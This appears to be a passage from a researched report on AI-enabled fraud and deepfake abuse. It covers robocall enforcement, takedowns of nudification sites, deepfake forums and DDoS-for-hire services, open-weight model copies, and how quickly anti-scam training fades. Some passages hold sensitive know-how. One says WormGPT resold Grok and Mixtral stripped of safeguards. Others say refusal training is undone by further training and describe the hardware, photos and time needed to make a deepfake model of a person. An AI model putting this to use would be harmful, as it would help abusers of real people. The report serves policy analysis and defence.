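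Known cases show that criminals use cloned voices, but not how often. Murray and colleagues report that the Royal Tiger gang, whose alleged leader Indian investigators arrested in June 2025, allegedly used voice cloning to impersonate government officials. Most mass robocall campaigns have less need for cloning, because a message about a loan or a car warranty works in any voice.

AI may change these mass campaigns more by letting the software hold a conversation. Prasad and colleagues found that robocallers increasingly wait for a person to respond before giving their full message, which also hides it from simple honeypots. They expect generative AI to speed up this trend. In 2024, a commercial honeypot that talked back collected 2,325 phone numbers that callers asked people to ring, while the university's honeypot, which said only "Hello", collected 247.

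### Have the controls failed?

If the number of calls stays level, the controls may be doing nothing, or they may be offsetting growth that would otherwise have occurred. Suppose that cheaper technology would increase unwanted calls by 20% a year, and that new controls prevent one call in six. The number then stays the same, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. Annual totals would also stay the same if there were no growth and the controls had no effect.

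The calls have levelled off, but not because robocallers ran out of people to ring. Americans received more than 100 unwanted robocalls per adult in 2025, and ignoring a call does not prevent another one the next day. When people stop answering, the calls become less profitable, which may limit their number. But unanswered calls cost so little that a robocaller can respond by dialling more people.

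The timing gives some support to the idea that controls reduce unwanted calls. Quilici told Murray and colleagues that the new law and enforcement reduced these calls until late 2023, when callers learned to exploit the loopholes. He added that telemarketers had realised that regulators were mostly pursuing obvious fraud. Complaints and calls to the honeypot also fell after 2021, although probably in part because callers switched to texts.

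Something similar may have happened in 2025. In August, the FCC cut off 1,388 phone companies that had not filed proper plans for preventing illegal calls. Total robocalls fell to a multi-year low in October, then rose more than 15% by the following July. The cut-off may have caused the low, but the total includes reminders and other legitimate calls, and some of the companies may have carried few illegal ones. The Congressional Research Service describes the same pattern after earlier crackdowns, as callers found new numbers or other ways around them.

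Better evidence comes from following individual campaigns. Prasad and colleagues studied Project Point of No Entry, in which the FTC pursued companies that brought illegal foreign calls into the United States. About 99% of the campaigns subject to enforcement stopped. The few that continued had spread their calls across as many as ten phone companies.

This probably overstates the effect, because an investigation began on average 387 days after the campaign's first observed call, and some campaigns would have ended anyway. The campaigns under investigation accounted for only 5.5% of the robocalls in the study. Enforcement can stop a campaign, but it is too slow and covers too few campaigns to end the problem.

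Fines have been even less effective. The FCC cannot sue to collect them and has to ask the Department of Justice to do so. Between January 2018 and November 2023, the FCC referred nine cases, and the department pursued two. Neither agency collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023. A $10 million penalty in 2024 went unpaid because the company responsible did not have the money.

Regulators are now trying to close the gaps. In October 2025, the FCC (2025) proposed making phone companies show accurate caller names, because call authentication often does not reveal who is calling. In May 2026, it opened a further proposal on authentication. Commissioner Olivia Trusty said that inconsistent use of authentication had given scammers room to operate (*Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, 2026). State attorneys general want phone companies to vet the businesses whose calls they carry, according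 to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies* (2026).

On 19 November 2026, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). Many illegal robocalls come from abroad, but the ban's effect will depend on whether callers can still rent numbers through other companies.

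The controls seem to have held down the number of calls but have not come close to ending them. They have probably offset some of the growth that cheaper calling would have produced, but nobody can say how much. They have affected fraud as a whole less than they have affected calls, because scammers could send texts instead. Unwanted calls rose after 2023, which showed that the gains did not last without new measures.

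## Harmful AI models and tools after they are withdrawn

A harm that depends on an AI tool could end the way SARS did if someone removed the tool and nothing replaced it. The main obstacle is that people who want to remove a tool often don't control all the copies.

| What someone withdraws | What this removes | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted service, which runs only on its operator's computers | Everyone's ability to make anything new with it | Earlier output, and users who want more |
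| A website or app | Its address, and some of its customers | The software, the operator's skills, spare addresses and loyal customers |
| Open weights | The official download page | Downloaded copies, copies on other sites and altered versions |

### Switching off a hosted service

Around the end of 2025, many users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress or humiliate women in photographs. After a public outcry, X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing people on 14 January.

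The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted over 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and the start of April 2026. Users posted most of them in the roughly two weeks before the restrictions on Grok. They still posted about 33,000 such requests in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok seemed to have stopped complying. Media attention peaked at about the same time as the requests, so the restrictions may not explain the whole decline.

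A hosted service can stop producing harmful material for all its users within days if its operator wants it to. This does not remove the images it has already made, and some from December were still on X in late March.

Criminal chatbots are harder to withdraw because they can run on someone else's model. WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards, went on sale on hacking forums in mid-2023. Its developer shut it down that August, but other sellers reused the name. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks found that one later version relied on Grok and another on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Grok's operator can close the account behind the Grok-based version, though the seller may open another. Mistral cannot switch off copies of Mixtral on other people's computers.

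### The closure of MrDeepfakes

In February 2018, Reddit banned a forum with over 90,000 subscribers where people shared fake pornography of celebrities. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that many members moved to a new site called MrDeepfakes. The site became one of the largest for sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos of real people.

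The deepfake pornography site MrDeepfakes shut down in May 2025, saying that an essential service provider had cut it off permanently. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined three other forums between November 2024 and September 2025. They used posts about other kinds of pornography on each forum to estimate how many deepfake posts it would have had without the closure and the new law. The actual number stayed at or above the estimate on all three. On two forums, activity rose only after the closure, but on the third it had started to rise earlier.

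This does not prove that the total number of deepfakes grew, because the study did not subtract what people would have posted on MrDeepfakes. Image generators were also improving, which could have increased the number even if nobody had changed sites. But two of the forums were already bigger than MrDeepfakes, so closing it left most of this material online. An earlier study had counted about 49,000 posts on MrDeepfakes. One of the two forums had about 104,000 in its deepfake section, and the other had about 359,000 in related categories, though some of those may not show real people.

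Search engines may also continue to list a site's pages after the authorities seize its domain. In September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized the domains of 12 sites with sexual images of 1,200 people (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 26 members, they found results from domains that no longer worked, in some cases because the authorities had seized them. They want search engines to delete all results from a domain as soon as this happens.

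### How quickly seized services recover

AI tools are too new for long-run studies of takedowns, but police have been closing websites called booters for years. Booters sell DDoS attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. They sell to people with little technical skill, for as little as a few dollars a month. Researchers record the attacks independently, so they can check whether closing the sites reduces the harm.

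In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues studied two rounds of seizures and reviewed earlier efforts. In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues found that the 2018 seizures reduced attacks only temporarily.

| Action | Effect on attacks | How long it lasted | Return of the seized services |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK search adverts warning that DDoS attacks are illegal, from December 2017 | Attacks on UK targets stopped growing | About six months, until soon after the adverts ended | None seized |
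| 15 sites seized, December 2018 | Temporary fall | A few weeks | At least one returned quickly |
| 48 services seized, December 2022 | Fell by 20–40% | About six weeks at most | 52% returned, half of them within 19 hours |
| 11 services seized, May 2023 | No clear fall | – | All returned, half of them within 42 hours |

Almost half of the booters (DDoS-for-hire services) seized in December 2022 never reopened, and those that did had 80 to 90% fewer visitors. The number of attacks still recovered, largely because new small services appeared. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures.

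If attacks fell by 30% and then returned steadily to normal over six weeks, the seizures would have prevented about 0.9 weeks' worth of attacks, or less than 2% of a year's total. This may overstate the effect, since two of the four datasets also showed a fall around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

Repeating the seizures did not obviously help. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first round drove out the less committed operators and left those most determined to continue. These operators were also better prepared the second time. The nine services police seized in both rounds typically had a new site running within an hour of registering its address.

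The campaign may have had a slower effect on attitudes. Five years earlier, people on a large hacking forum had mocked the police for lacking skill, but by 2023 they were more worried about arrest. The warnings in the 2017 adverts had a larger and longer-lasting effect than either round of seizures, and cost only a few thousand pounds.

Botnets, which are networks of infected devices under one person's control, can be even harder to remove than booters. A seized booter can't return until its operator does some work, but a botnet's infections can continue for years after someone tries to shut it down, as happened with Mozi.

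### Nudification sites and the EU ban

A nudification tool, or nudifier, uses AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites offering such tools, which together had over 40 million visitors a month. Some charge as little as $1 an image.

Like booters, these sites can move easily. The institute examined 28 of them closely and found at least 12 groups of web addresses, each of which seemed to have a single operator, so closing one address may leave the others working. About 80% of all the sites hid the owner's name. One of the busiest had registered companies in England and Belize, but its terms of service specified Estonian law.

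On 2 December 2026, the European Union banned AI systems that make images of child sexual abuse or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, and victims can go directly to court.

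*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the only one to disappear was governed by Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament and a target of deepfakes, said that "a ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras".

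The sites seemed to have tried to comply mostly by asking users to confirm that they had consent. To test ten sites without harming anyone, Mantzarlis uploaded a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

One day is too short to judge the ban, because regulators had not yet had time to impose fines and the Commission was still collecting comments on its guidelines. But the test shows that most of the leading sites had stayed open despite the threat of a large fine.

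Measuring the ban's effect will also require a consistent list of sites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's top ten averaged about 54 million visits a month the following winter, and the ten sites that Mantzarlis checked had 38 million in October 2026. Each study chose its own sites, and the institute included general tools for swapping faces and editing images, so these figures don't show that visits surged and then declined.

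### Cutting off payments, apps and search results

Operators of harmful sites depend on other companies to reach customers and collect payments. When those companies withdraw, a site may survive but earn much less. In 2017, PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and the booters' revenue dropped significantly. They then switched to cryptocurrency, which is less convenient for many customers.

Nudification sites have more money at stake. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* estimated that 85 of them together earned up to $36 million a year. Many already have ways around a payment ban. Some display the logos of familiar card companies but route payments through cryptocurrency firms. Others accept Telegram Stars, the messaging app's currency, which users can buy through Apple or Google. One site recruits people to take payments through their personal accounts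 and advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. These methods keep money coming in, but the operator has to share it with more people.

App stores seem to have had some success against nudification apps, although the evidence conflicts. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps made specifically for nudification in Apple's or Google's store in November 2025. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found some in March 2026, perhaps because it used different search terms. By June, the same searches no longer returned them.

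The websites remained easy to reach. About 52% of visits to the institute's top ten sites came from people who went straight to the address, and 25% came from unpaid search results. Removing the sites from search engines would therefore affect only a quarter of visits at first, though it could gradually reduce the number of new users. Booters have almost vanished from search results since British police asked Google to remove them in 2024. The attack records that Vu and colleagues studied end in June 2023, so they do not cover any effect this had on attacks.

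Companies that keep websites running may have more power. Cloudflare, which protects sites and speeds up their delivery, served 58% of the 181 nudification sites. It was also the most common hosting provider in a study of 88 sites with sexual deepfakes, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). One such company could disrupt many sites at once, but their operators could soon move to a competitor. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue therefore recommends that providers act together.

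### Copies and variants of open weights

Closing every nudification site would still leave the models that can make the images. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis tested labelled their model as Qwen, which has open weights. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can use it to build another site or run it on their own computer.

People can also adapt a model to depict a particular person. One technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. The result is a small file that works with the original model and is easy to share.

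In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) identified almost 35,000 publicly available model variants designed to depict real people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most of the variants were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Of the roughly 2,000 variants they studied more closely, 96% depicted women. Many had labels or descriptions that suggested a sexual purpose, although Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people.

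Each variant had about 430 downloads on average. If Civitai deleted a variant with that many downloads and 99% of the people who had downloaded it deleted their copies, about four copies would remain, and anyone who had one could upload it again. The number could be lower because some people probably downloaded the same file twice, but downloads vary widely, and a popular variant would leave many more copies.

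Even if every copy of a variant were deleted, someone could make a new one in as little as 15 minutes, using as few as 20 photographs and an expensive consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hawkins and colleagues counted the variants without tracking removals, so their study cannot show how often deleted ones reappear. But finding and reporting a variant could easily take longer than making a replacement.

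The original models are harder to replace than their variants, because training a model from scratch takes far more data and computing power than adapting an existing one. Removing an original would therefore achieve much more than removing variants, but only if it happened before many people had copies. The AI worm described earlier ran on an open-weight model, so the model's developer could not have stopped it by closing an account.

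### Why old models stay dangerous

Software usually falls out of use as better versions appear, and many people will switch to a newer model that is easier to use or makes better images. An old model may also stop working with newer programs unless someone maintains it, and its users still need suitable hardware.

An old model can take a long time to fall out of use. At the time of the study by Hawkins and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, was still being downloaded over 3 million times a month. The main version of Flux, a newer and more advanced family of models, had 1.1 million monthly downloads. Automated systems can download the same model repeatedly, so these figures do not give the number of users, but the older model had clearly not disappeared. The number of deepfake variants also grew faster after Flux was released in August 2024, so the new model added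 to the problem.

The harm a model can do depends on the defences of its targets, so it does not shrink when better models make that model obsolete. If an old model can break into 30% of the computers on a network and a new one can break into 50%, the old one can still break into the same 30% unless the owners improve their defences. Criminals may switch to the new model, but that does not make their victims safer.

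Someone whose photograph is online has even less protection, since no patch can stop a model from turning it into a fake nude. An image convincing enough to humiliate a schoolgirl in 2023 could do the same today, even if newer models produce better ones. An old model becomes less harmful with age only where defences have improved enough to stop it.

### Making withdrawal more lasting

Developers have the most control before they publish a model's weights. In a staged release, a developer might first give a small group access, then offer a hosted service to the public, and publish the weights last. The developer can reverse each step except the last. Grok's image generator was a hosted service when its abuse became obvious, so new restrictions could apply to every user at once. If people had been running their own copies, they could have ignored the restrictions.

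Staged release works only if the abuse appears during the early stages and no competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime. A developer that never publishes the weights can still respond to abuse that appears later, but users then have to send their data to the company, and researchers cannot freely examine or adapt the model. The decision to withdraw a harmful feature also stays with a company that may be making money from it.

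Another option is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that even a copied model lacks the knowledge to cause certain harms. Developers more often train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this with a little further training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models trained on data without text that could help someone make biological weapons. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

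Someone with more time, data and computing power might still restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if a user supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering makes misuse harder, and works best when the missing information is hard to find.

Filtering training data is less promising for sexual deepfakes, because pornography is easy to find and people already retrain image models with a few photographs. In their 2026 review, Ding and colleagues also cite evidence that models can produce images of child sexual abuse even after developers filter their training data. A model might do this by combining what it has learned from separate, legal pictures of children and of naked adults. To prevent this, developers would have to remove one of those subjects almost entirely, which would make the model less useful for other purposes. Filtering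 a new model's training data also doesn't change the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.

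## How long warnings and training protect people

Nobody can withdraw every copy of a harmful AI model, so defence depends partly on the people criminals target, who can learn to recognise deception. Researchers have measured how long this learning lasts, mostly with fake news, investment fraud and phishing emails. In most of their experiments, much of the learning faded within a few months.

### From McGuire's experiments to online games

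In the early 1960s, the American psychologist William McGuire tried to make people harder to persuade by first showing them weakened arguments against their beliefs. He chose beliefs that his participants had rarely heard questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments for the belief, while others read a few arguments against it, each followed by a rebuttal. When both groups later read a stronger attack on the belief, the second group held on to it better, even if the attack used arguments they had not seen.

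McGuire thought the weak attack gave people a reason to defend their belief by showing them it could be challenged, and the rebuttals showed them how to defend it. Psychologists call this method psychological inoculation. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation, describes the modern version as warning people that someone may try to manipulate them, then showing them a weakened example of the manipulation.

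Many recent versions of this training teach people to recognise manipulation techniques instead of defending a single belief. In the online game *Bad News*, players take the role of someone who spreads fake news and learn tricks such as impersonating an expert or provoking outrage. Researchers have also made short videos about manipulative language, which over 5 million American YouTube users have seen as adverts.

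### How quickly people forget

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, asked people to rate the reliability of headlines before and after playing the game *Bad News* or, in the control group, *Tetris*. In one experiment, participants rated headlines again at regular intervals, and the *Bad News* players were still more sceptical of fake ones after three months. In another, participants rated no more headlines for two months, and by then *Bad News* no longer had a statistically significant effect.

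*Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2020) gives the ratings from the second experiment. The 54 players first rated fake headlines an average of 3.14 on a seven-point scale. This fell to 2.64 after the game and rose to 2.90 two months later, so about half of the improvement was lost. The Tetris players also became slightly more sceptical. Subtracting their change leaves an effect of 0.42 points right after the game and 0.15 two months later.

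The regular tests in the first experiment probably worked as practice. Capewell, Maertens and colleagues examined this in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, using a video and a game in experiments with 503 and 673 people. People who took no test straight after the video did no better than a control group 48 hours later. Someone who sees an advert on YouTube doesn't usually take a test afterwards, so many experiments may overstate how long such adverts work.

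*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which compared three kinds of training and had 11,759 participants in all. It gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between the trained and untrained groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Some participants received a booster, a second piece of training, after about nine days.

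| Training | Effect right after | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about a false claim on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

With a d of 0.74, the average trained person does better than about 77% of untrained people, compared with 61% for a d of 0.28 and 50% if training had no effect. The text lost almost half of its effect in eight days but much less in the following three weeks. If the effect had kept halving every eight days, d would have been only about 0.06 at the end.

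The video's effect lasted surprisingly well, but its viewers had rated social media posts straight after watching it, which may have helped them remember it. Nearly half of the participants in the text and game experiments dropped out before the one-month test, and those who stayed may have been more interested in the subject.

People seem to lose their protection mainly because they forget what they learned, and much less because they stop caring. A booster video that reminded people how to spot emotional language gave the best result, 0.44. One that only stressed the danger of misinformation gave 0.26, hardly more than the 0.23 without any booster. People who remembered more of the training also resisted misinformation better.

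### Warnings about fraud

*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 1,976 American adults. One group watched a three-minute video about five tricks that fraudsters use, such as promising huge returns or claiming an offer will soon run out. A second group read the same information, and a third received no training. Participants then said how likely they were to invest in two offers based on real frauds and one genuine offer.

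On a scale from 1 to 10, untrained people rated their interest in the frauds at 5.4 on average, and trained people rated theirs at about 3.1. Interest in the genuine offer fell much less, from 5.1 to about 4.7. Six months later, the effect of the first training had almost entirely disappeared. People who had received only that training rated their interest in the frauds at 5.6 or 5.7, compared with 5.8 for untrained people.

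Half of the trained participants had received a reminder after three months. At six months, this group rated the frauds 5.2, so they kept roughly a quarter of the original benefit. Even they found the frauds more attractive than the genuine investments, which they rated 4.6. The experiment measured only what people said they would do with imaginary money.

The reminder mostly helped people who already knew a lot about finance or did well on tests of reasoning and vocabulary. Burke and colleagues found no clear benefit among the third of participants with the lowest scores on either measure. Six months later, those with the lowest test scores who had only read the text were more optimistic about the frauds than similar people with no training.

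Another experiment, described in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, shows that a warning about one scam can help against a different one. Volunteers telephoned 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. They warned some about one scam and others about another, and asked the rest about television. Two or four weeks later, callers tried a mock version of the first scam. Both warnings made people less likely to fall for it, but the effect of the warning about that exact scam seemed to weaken over time, while the effect of the other did not. General caution may therefore last longer than knowledge of a particular scam.

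### Phishing training at work

Many employers train their staff to recognise phishing emails. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) studied one such course at a German state surveying office, using results from 409 employees. Participants looked at screenshots of 10 phishing emails and 10 legitimate ones and had to tell them apart. A different group took this test at each stage of the study.

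Someone who distrusts every email will catch all the phishing ones, so the researchers used a score that also counts false alarms:

d′ = z(share of phishing emails caught) − z(share of genuine emails wrongly flagged)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. An employee who catches 80% of phishing emails and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones scores 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, while one who guesses scores 0.

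The average score was 1.11 before the course, 2.13 right after it and 1.60 four months later, a loss of about half the gain. After six and eight months, employees no longer did significantly better than before the course. But the six-month group had only 37 people, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

Reinheimer and colleagues also tested several kinds of reminder at six months. Employees who watched a video or worked through interactive examples still did better at twelve months than untrained employees had. But those two groups had only 17 and 12 people, so this is weak evidence that the effect of a single reminder lasts half a year.

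This test shows whether employees can spot a phishing email when they are looking for one, but at work they are usually busy with something else. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports on simulated attacks on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, over eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked on a fake phishing link saw one of four kinds of training page, or only an error message if they were in the control group.

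On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email mattered far more. About 31% of recipients clicked on a message about a vacation policy change, but fewer than 2% clicked on one about an Outlook password. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no visible difference either. Employees who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier. The lessons may have faded within weeks, or they may never have changed employees' behavior at work.

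The results were poor partly because employees hardly looked at the training pages. They closed over half of them within ten seconds and completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing link than those who started one but did not finish. This may be because more careful people are more likely to finish a lesson, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished a plain page of advice were no less likely to click.

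Lain and colleagues (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, had already tested 14,773 employees of another organisation over 15 months. According to Ho and colleagues, that study found no benefit from training pages and some evidence of harm. In a later study with fewer employees, Lain's team found a small benefit, but emails that only warned of the consequences of failing another test worked just as well. Employees may have needed a reminder that phishing exists more than a lesson in how to recognise it.

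### When the warning sign stops being true

People can remember a lesson and still be fooled if it is out of date. Advice about phishing used to include looking for "https" in a web address, which shows that the connection is encrypted. Criminals can use https too, so the German course had to teach employees not to rely on it.

AI makes more of these warning signs unreliable. Bad grammar used to give many scam emails away, but AI models can now write fluently in many languages. People learned to spot AI images by counting fingers, because early image generators often drew too many, but this stopped working once the generators improved.

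Learning to recognise artificial voices has the same problem, and Mai and colleagues found that practice barely helped their listeners. Barrington and colleagues used newer voice clones, and their listeners recognised fewer of them, but the two tests were too different to show how much harder artificial voices have become to recognise.

To find out whether skill at detecting artificial speech survives a new generator, researchers would have to train people on one generator, then test them and an untrained group on a later one. If both groups did equally well, the trained group would have learned only the flaws of the first generator.

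A booster can remind people of a warning sign they have forgotten, but if the sign is no longer reliable, the reminder could do harm by renewing their confidence in it. Someone who has heard twice that fake voices sound robotic may be more inclined to trust a fake voice that sounds natural.

Broader lessons should stay true for longer. A fraudster with a perfect voice clone still needs the victim to send money, usually before checking with anyone. But broad lessons may be harder to remember. Maertens and colleagues suggest that the effect of their text lasted longer than that of the game partly because the text dealt with one false claim, which people could easily recognise later. Someone designing a warning may therefore have to choose between a specific lesson that people remember and a general one that stays useful.

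### A year of protection with and without boosters

Suppose a course protects everyone at first, and the protected share then halves every two months. This is close to what happened to the *Bad News* players who took no tests in between. After a year, the share has halved six times, leaving 1/64, or about 1.6%, protected.

Suppose everyone gets a booster after three, six and nine months, and each booster restores full protection. By the end of the year, three months after the last booster, the protected share has halved one and a half times, to 35%. The table adds two less favourable cases. In one, each booster reaches a random 24% of people, the share of training pages that the hospital employees completed. In the other, boosters reach everyone but repeat the original lesson, while the share of scams that lesson works against halves every six months.

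| Boosters | Protected after a year | Average over the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 24% |
| Every three months, reaching everyone | 35% | 62% |
| Every three months, reaching 24% of people each time | 12% | 35% |
| Every three months, reaching everyone, but with an outdated lesson | 9% | 35% |

In the last case, even unlimited boosters could protect at most 25% of people at the end of the year, because by then the lesson would work against only a quarter of scams. Updating the boosters could fix this if their writers learn about new scams soon enough.

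The figures in the table are too high in assuming that the course protects everyone, which no real course does. If the course and the boosters worked for only half of the people, every figure would be half as large. On the other hand, people seem to forget quickly at first and more slowly later, so the figures may understate how much protection remains. If protection halved every four months, as the German employees' scores roughly did, 12.5% would remain after a year without boosters and 59% with them.

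### Where the comparison with immunity fails

Immunity to measles also protects other people, because someone who doesn't catch the disease can't pass it on. Learning to resist fraud usually doesn't protect others in this way. For example, an employee who deletes a phishing email doesn't stop the criminal from sending the same email to a coworker.

In an office, one person's mistake can also harm everyone else. Suppose that 12% of untrained employees click on a phishing email, that training reduces this to 10.3%, and that employees decide independently. In a team of 20, if a single click is enough to let the attacker in, training reduces the chance of that happening only from 92% to 89%.

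The comparison with epidemics works better for deceptions that victims pass on, such as a false story or a phishing email sent from a hacked account to the owner's contacts. Suppose each person who believes a story convinces 1.5 others on average, so that its reproduction number, R, is 1.5. Training that stops a third of those others from believing it lowers R to 1, and the story keeps spreading but no longer speeds up. If the training wears off until it stops only a fifth of them, R rises to 1.2 and the spread speeds up again.

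Training could also protect others by making fraud unprofitable, but this is harder when attempts are cheap. In Squire's experiment with fake furniture sellers, one $35 deposit from every 2,300 buyers would have covered the cost of the AI. If one buyer in 500 would normally pay and training stopped half of those payments, one in 1,000 would still pay. The seller would take in more than twice the cost of the AI and have little reason to stop.

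People can pass on a warning by talking about it, which researchers call post-inoculation talk. If enough people did this, resistance might spread through a group of friends, which immunity to measles can't do. But the listeners would also forget, and a story about how a friend nearly fell for a scam may teach them only about that scam.

Being deceived does not reliably make people immune either. Gallup found that many fraud victims lose money more than once. Ho and colleagues describe a study of employees who had failed at least five simulated phishing attacks in two years. Even after an intensive course, they continued to fail more often than their coworkers. People who avoid attacks are not necessarily immune, since hundreds of the hospital employees avoided seven simulated attacks and then clicked on the eighth.

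### The case for training anyway

Supporters of training point out that small effects add up. In an organisation with 20,000 employees, a click rate 1.7 percentage points lower means about 340 fewer clicks on each phishing email that reaches everyone. Roughly 15 million Americans lost money to scams in 2025, and a national campaign that protected 1% of them would have spared 150,000 people.

Reminders also take little time, since a three-minute video every three months adds up to 12 minutes a year. In an announcement by FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, Gerri Walsh of its foundation said the fraud experiment showed "the need for repeated exposure to educational resources". Burke added that short online lessons could easily reach more people. Another study featured by the FINRA Foundation found that people who had not already heard of a scam were more likely to respond to it and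 lose money.

This is a good reason to repeat warnings, especially when a new scam appears, but a much weaker reason to expect training to end a harm, since someone has to keep funding and updating the reminders. Maertens and colleagues caution that psychological inoculation generally protects people less than a vaccine does and wears off faster.

Supporters have a stronger answer to better fakes, which is to teach people what to do instead of what to look for. For example, people can call a relative back on their usual number, and an employee who receives new bank details from a supplier can ring a contact they already know. These rules work as well against a perfect clone as against a bad one, so they don't go out of date when a better generator appears.

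People can still forget such a rule, or ignore it when they are frightened, so it needs reminders too. It also has to specify how to check. Some of the guarded buyers in Squire's experiment paid after the seller invented a phone number. Calling a number that the seller provides proves very little, because an accomplice or another AI model can answer. A bank customer is safer calling the number printed on their card.

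## What general distrust costs

People who can't keep up with new kinds of fakes can protect themselves more simply by believing less of everything. But someone who ignores every call from an unknown number will also miss calls from the hospital.

### Discernment and response bias

A warning can improve people's discernment, the ability to tell true from false, or shift their response bias, the tendency to call things false whether or not they are. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* compares this to reading a radar screen, where each blip may be a plane or static. An operator who reports every blip never misses a plane but raises many false alarms.

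In the same way, a hit is a fake that someone calls fake, and a false alarm is a genuine item that they call fake. The score d′, which the researchers used to test German employees on phishing emails, measures discernment. A second score, c, measures response bias:

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A c of 0 means the person leans neither way, and a negative c means they lean towards answering "fake". The table gives invented results for a person who judges 100 fakes and 100 genuine items.

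| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 60 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| After a warning that only raises suspicion | 80 | 40 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| After training that improves discernment | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 |

The person who received the warning judges 140 of the 200 items correctly, the same number as before. A researcher who counted only the hits would miss this and think the warning worked as well as the training.

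Outside a test, genuine items usually far outnumber fakes, which makes the warning look worse. If one item in 20 is fake, a person who has been warned rejects 10 more fakes per 1,000 items, but also 190 more genuine items.

AI models can have the same bias. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 96% of AI-generated portraits but also called 68% of real photographs AI, for a d′ of about 1.3. Young adults recognised 85% of the AI portraits but wrongly flagged only 14% of the real photographs, for a d′ of about 2.1.

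### The dispute over inoculation games

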